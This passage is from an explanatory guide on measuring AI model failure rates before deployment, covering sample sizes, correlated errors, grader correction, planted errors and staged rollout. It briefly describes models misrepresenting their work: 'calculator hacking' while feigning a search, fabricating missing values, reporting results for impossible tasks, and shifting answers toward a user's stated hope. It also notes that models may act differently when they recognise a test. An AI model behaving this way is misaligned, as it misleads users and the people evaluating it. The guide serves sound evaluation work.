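3. Set the reliability threshold, the number of cases and the rule for passing before anyone sees a result.
4. Draw cases at random from realistic work.
5. Grade the outputs without knowing which system or person produced them.
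6. Calculate the upper confidence limit on the failure rate.
7. Accept the model if that limit is below the threshold. Otherwise add oversight, narrow the task or reject the model.

Zhao gives an example of a complete reliability claim for a model that answers customers' billing disputes. The company accepts a given version of the model only if the 95% upper limit on its rate of serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%, for a stated group of customers and a stated period.

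Writing down what counts as a failure takes work. For *Into the Unknown*, scientists made 112 edits to the draft tasks and grading criteria. This work can help make grading consistent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues set their checker's rules before anyone labelled a number, and their two annotators agreed closely on the 48 numbers that both had labelled (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

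### Why a benchmark average is not enough

A benchmark average depends on the mix of tasks in the benchmark, which may differ from the mix in a team's work. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A team whose work is 80% like the easier set and 20% like the harder one should expect about 84% accuracy, or about 62% if the proportions are reversed.

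Models with high average accuracy can also differ greatly in reliability. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested small models on many variants of the same school mathematics problems. Among models with over 99.9% accuracy, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. Failures were also concentrated on a few inputs. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures came when a fraction in the question was 2/7. In data extraction, failures could similarly be concentrated on a table layout that the model misreads.

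### How many clean trials a team needs

If a model fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a test of 300 cases without a failure shows that the failure rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). Each failure raises the number of trials the team needs to support the same limit.

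| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | about 950 | about 1,260 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |

The test needs fewer cases at a lower confidence level. At 90% confidence, the numbers for a 5% limit fall to 45, 77 and 105, according to *CORE-RL* (2026).

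*Bellman Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule assumes a number of trials fixed in advance. Suppose a team plans to accept a model if it completes 598 trials without a failure, but after seeing one failure extends the test to 950 trials and accepts the model if there are no more. A model that fails exactly 0.5% of the time would pass this procedure about 7.6% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

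The smallest possible test also rejects many good models. With a limit of 0.5%, a model whose true failure rate is 0.1% has only a 55% chance of completing 598 trials without a failure. If the team instead plans 1,260 trials and allows up to two failures, the model's chance of passing rises to 87%.

Long pipelines need very low error rates at each step. For a 100-step pipeline to be error-free 95% of the time, each step can fail at most about 0.05% of the time (1 − 0.95^(1/100)). Showing this takes about 5,800 steps without an error. The team could instead run the whole pipeline 59 times without an error, which takes about as many steps but doesn't require the steps within a run to be independent. Full runs can be slow. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took just over 14 hours per paper on average, so 59 runs one after another would take about 850 hours.

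### Errors that share a run

Claims from the same run share data and code, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If each run contains m claims and the correlation between errors in the same run is ρ, the sample must be larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 claims per run and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the test needs about 2,870 clean claims instead of 598, which takes 144 runs. If the correlation were 1, each run would be entirely right or entirely wrong, and its 20 claims would count as a single trial.

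A correlation of 0.2 is realistic, and some are much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers per prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation was about 0.9 in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions per rule. Correcting for it widened the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

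The team can't estimate how correlated failures are from a test with no failures. It can use an estimate from an earlier test that did have failures, or conservatively count each run as one trial.

The textbook formula for a confidence interval gives a margin of error of zero if a test has no failures, however few cases it had. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found in simulations that the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are more accurate when performance is high. The table above uses Clopper-Pearson limits.

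### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Grading 2,870 claims by hand is slow, so a team may use a language model as the grader. The grader's sensitivity is then the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs it passes. The observed rate, meaning the share of outputs it flags, depends on these two figures just as the share of diary entries labelled "pain" did. Solving the same formula for the true rate gives

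true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of outputs, the true failure rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. About two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 0.97, the same 3% implies a true rate of zero, and with 0.99 it implies 2.5%. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 750 sound outputs checked by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty.

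When failures are rare, it is usually easier to have a person recheck every flagged output. In the example, this would leave confirmed failures in 1.03% of outputs, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives the same 1.3% without using the specificity. The sensitivity still matters when a test finds no failures. If the grader misses a fifth of failures, the team needs about 750 trials with no detected failures, instead of 598, to rule out a rate of 0.5%.

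Sensitivity can be far below 0.8. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports that a language model asked once for a verdict approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers.

A grader's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used the same grader on biology answers from two models. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator in the correction for grader error, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can rank the worse model first with high statistical confidence. A team that switches models should measure its grader's error rates again.

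### Choosing the test cases

The most realistic test cases come from the team's own past work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off real conversations just before the model's reply, had an unreleased model write the reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Most of the resulting forecasts were within two to five times the rate they measured after release.

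Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product, so a research team should test with the tools it will use, including databases that sometimes fail.

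Real cases are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave differently if it thinks someone is evaluating it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of standard test runs as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

A random sample may contain few of the situations in which models misreport most, so the team should add cases of each kind.

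| Kind of case | Example | Failure to count |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A trial paper that never gives the number of dropouts | The model enters a number |
| Impossible task | A data file that contains only column names | The model reports results |
| Stated hope | The same papers, with and without a remark that walking obviously works | The model picks a more favourable time point |
| Long run | A whole review, from search to write-up | The report describes work that the logs don't show |

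The cases where the user states a hoped-for result need a baseline, because a model may change its answer when a request is merely repeated. The team should run the neutral request twice and check whether adding the hope changes more answers than repetition does. All the cases should use the prompt planned for real use, since a few sentences of pressure in a prompt can greatly increase undisclosed fabrication. Some cases should look impossible but have a solution, because otherwise a model that always gives up would pass.

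When combining these results with those from the random sample, the team should weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in real work. Suppose 5% of values are missing from the papers, and a model gets 0.5% of the available values wrong but invents a value for 10% of the missing ones. Its error rate in use is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1%. Without weighting, a test with no missing values would give 0.5%, and one in which half the values were missing would give over 5%.

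Hard cases can provide strong evidence about a model if good and bad models perform very differently on them. In Kaur's example, 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones fail a test, so passing it once divides the odds that a model is bad by nine. About 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure would provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But a team rarely knows how often good and bad models would fail its test.

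### Planting errors to test the checks

A team can measure a check's catch rate by planting known errors in correct output and counting how many the check finds. If reviewers find 54 of 60 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% lower confidence limit is only about 81%. The smallest test that could show a catch rate of at least 90% with the same confidence uses 29 planted errors, and reviewers would have to find all of them.

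Planted errors also help estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 75% of the planted errors and find 12 real ones, there were probably about 16 real ones, of which about 4 are still in the data. This works only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. A figure multiplied by ten is too obvious. Better choices are a follow-up number entered as a baseline number, or a plausible value entered where the paper gives none.

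Planting a few errors during ordinary use keeps the measurement up to date and gives reviewers a reason to stay alert. The team must keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before analysing the data.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by direct testing takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic present a method that requires less testing. They estimate the probability that each prompt in a small test produces the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Even a prompt that has never produced the behaviour may have a small chance of doing so.

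Much of the risk comes from the few worst prompts. If p is the probability of failure on the worst prompt expected among n prompts, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly linearly with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten worst prompts in a small test and extend it to a larger n. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem but not to show that a model meets a 0.5% limit. The method also assumes that future prompts are similar to those in the test.

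Later methods make the failure more common, then correct the estimate to account for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make it less safe, samples from the altered model and reweights the results. A failure that is 100 times as likely in the altered model as in the original counts as a hundredth of a failure.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that makes failures more common by reversing the effect of safety training. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, the method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs token probabilities from the model before and after the training, which a team renting a closed model doesn't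 have.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how rare bad replies are using only prompts and the model's replies. The method searches in stages for prompts that produce worse and worse replies and tracks how rare each stage is, with as few as 200 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues tested only overlong and repetitive replies and used artificial prompts, so they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

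A simpler approach that suits most research teams is to test difficult cases more often than they occur and then reweight the results. Kim and colleagues automated this for mathematics problems and reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. Suppose 5% of a team's values come from a table layout on which the model fails 8% of the time, and the model fails on 0.1% of the rest. Testing 500 values from that layout and 500 from the rest, then weighting the results by 5% and 95%, is about as precise as testing 2,300 values at random. The saving is far smaller than 156-fold, but the team only needs to know which layout is difficult.

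### Introducing the model in stages

A test never matches real work exactly, so a model that passes should still take over gradually.

| Stage | What people do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Do the work as before, while the model does it separately without affecting the results | The model's error rate is consistent with the test |
| Full review | Check every output before anyone uses it | The model's errors before correction are below the limit for unsupervised use |
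| Sampled review | Check a random share of outputs | None, since sampling continues as long as the team uses the model |

Parallel running shows where the model and the people disagree. Someone who doesn't know which answer came from the model should settle each disagreement. Parallel running misses cases where both make the same error, so the team should also check some of the values on which they agree.

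Even when people review every output, they miss some errors, so the number they find understates the model's error rate. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and find 32, the model probably made about 40.

A team that checks only a sample of values needs a rule for when to return to checking all of them. Suppose it checks 80 of the 800 values in each review, or 400 over five reviews. It would expect to find about 2 errors if the error rate were 0.5% and about 8 if the rate had risen to 2%. If the team returned to full checking after finding six errors in the latest 400 checked values, it would do so needlessly about 2% of the time at the lower rate and would detect the higher rate about 81% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the team catches every error in the values it checks.

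A confirmed fabrication, a fall in the catch rate for planted errors, or a sudden change in how many fields the model leaves blank should also trigger a return, without waiting for a count. One confirmed fabrication is enough because fabrications tend to cluster, and the same run may contain more.

A change to the model, prompt or tools calls for a new test. Zhao would also retest after changes to the search system, the filters or the software that routes requests between models. New kinds of task are another reason to retest, and *Bellman Language Models* restarts its count of clean trials when the mix of tasks changes. A provider may also change a hosted model without telling its users, so the team could run the same 50 stored cases every week and investigate any shift in the answers.

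Retesting can take less work than the original test. If a new version gives the same value as the old one in 2,900 of 3,000 graded cases, people have to grade only the 100 that differ. The team should not use the test cases to improve its prompt, or the model will score better on them than on new papers.

### A worked decision for data extraction

Suppose the team reviewing walking programmes wants a model to extract its 800 values for a treatment guideline. It could let the model work alone or have a person check every value against the trial paper. After a break-even calculation, the team decides it needs 95% confidence that at most 2% of the values in the final dataset contain a major error. The limit is the same with or without a reviewer, because a wrong value does the same harm either way.

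The team adapts the error definitions of Oami and colleagues. Errors that could change the pooled result, such as a wrong number of participants or events, are major, while rounding mistakes are minor. The team also counts every invented value as major.

For the test, the team draws 150 papers at random from its earlier reviews and asks the model for 20 values from each. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between errors in the same paper, the 3,000 values are equivalent to 625 independent ones. To qualify for unsupervised use, the model can therefore make at most 31 major errors, or about 1% of the 3,000 values. Two people grade the values separately, without knowing whether each came from the model or a person, and a third settles disagreements.

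The team finds 54 major errors. The measured rate of 1.8% is below the allowed maximum, but its upper confidence limit is about 3%, so the team rejects unsupervised use.

To see whether supervised use would meet the limit, the team plants 60 errors, and its reviewers catch 54. To be 95% confident in the error rate and the catch rate together, the team calculates a 97.5% confidence bound for each. The model's error rate is at most 3.2%, and the reviewers catch at least 79% of errors, so they miss at most 21%. At most 3.2% × 21%, or about 0.7%, of the final values would contain a major error. This is well below the 2% limit, so the team accepts the model for supervised use, provided that reviewers correct every error they catch and that real errors are no harder to find than planted ones.

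The team also tests the model on 50 papers that report two time points. When the request mentions that the researcher expects a benefit, the model changes its choice of time point in 8 papers, compared with 1 when the team repeats the neutral request. The team therefore requires prompts to name the time point and leave out any expected results.

The team reviews the 54 errors and finds that 36 came from 15 papers that show their results only in graphs. The other 135 papers had 18 errors in 2,700 values, a rate of 0.7% with an upper limit of about 1.6%. Because the team decided to exclude the graph-only papers after seeing the errors, it would need to confirm this result on a fresh sample before letting the model work alone on the remaining papers.

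Another test of 150 papers would take about 265 hours in total, with two graders each spending 53 minutes per paper. Dropping the reviewer saves at most 35 hours per review, so the team would recover the time spent on the test only after about eight reviews, and a change of model before then could require another test. A team that does two reviews a year should keep the reviewer.
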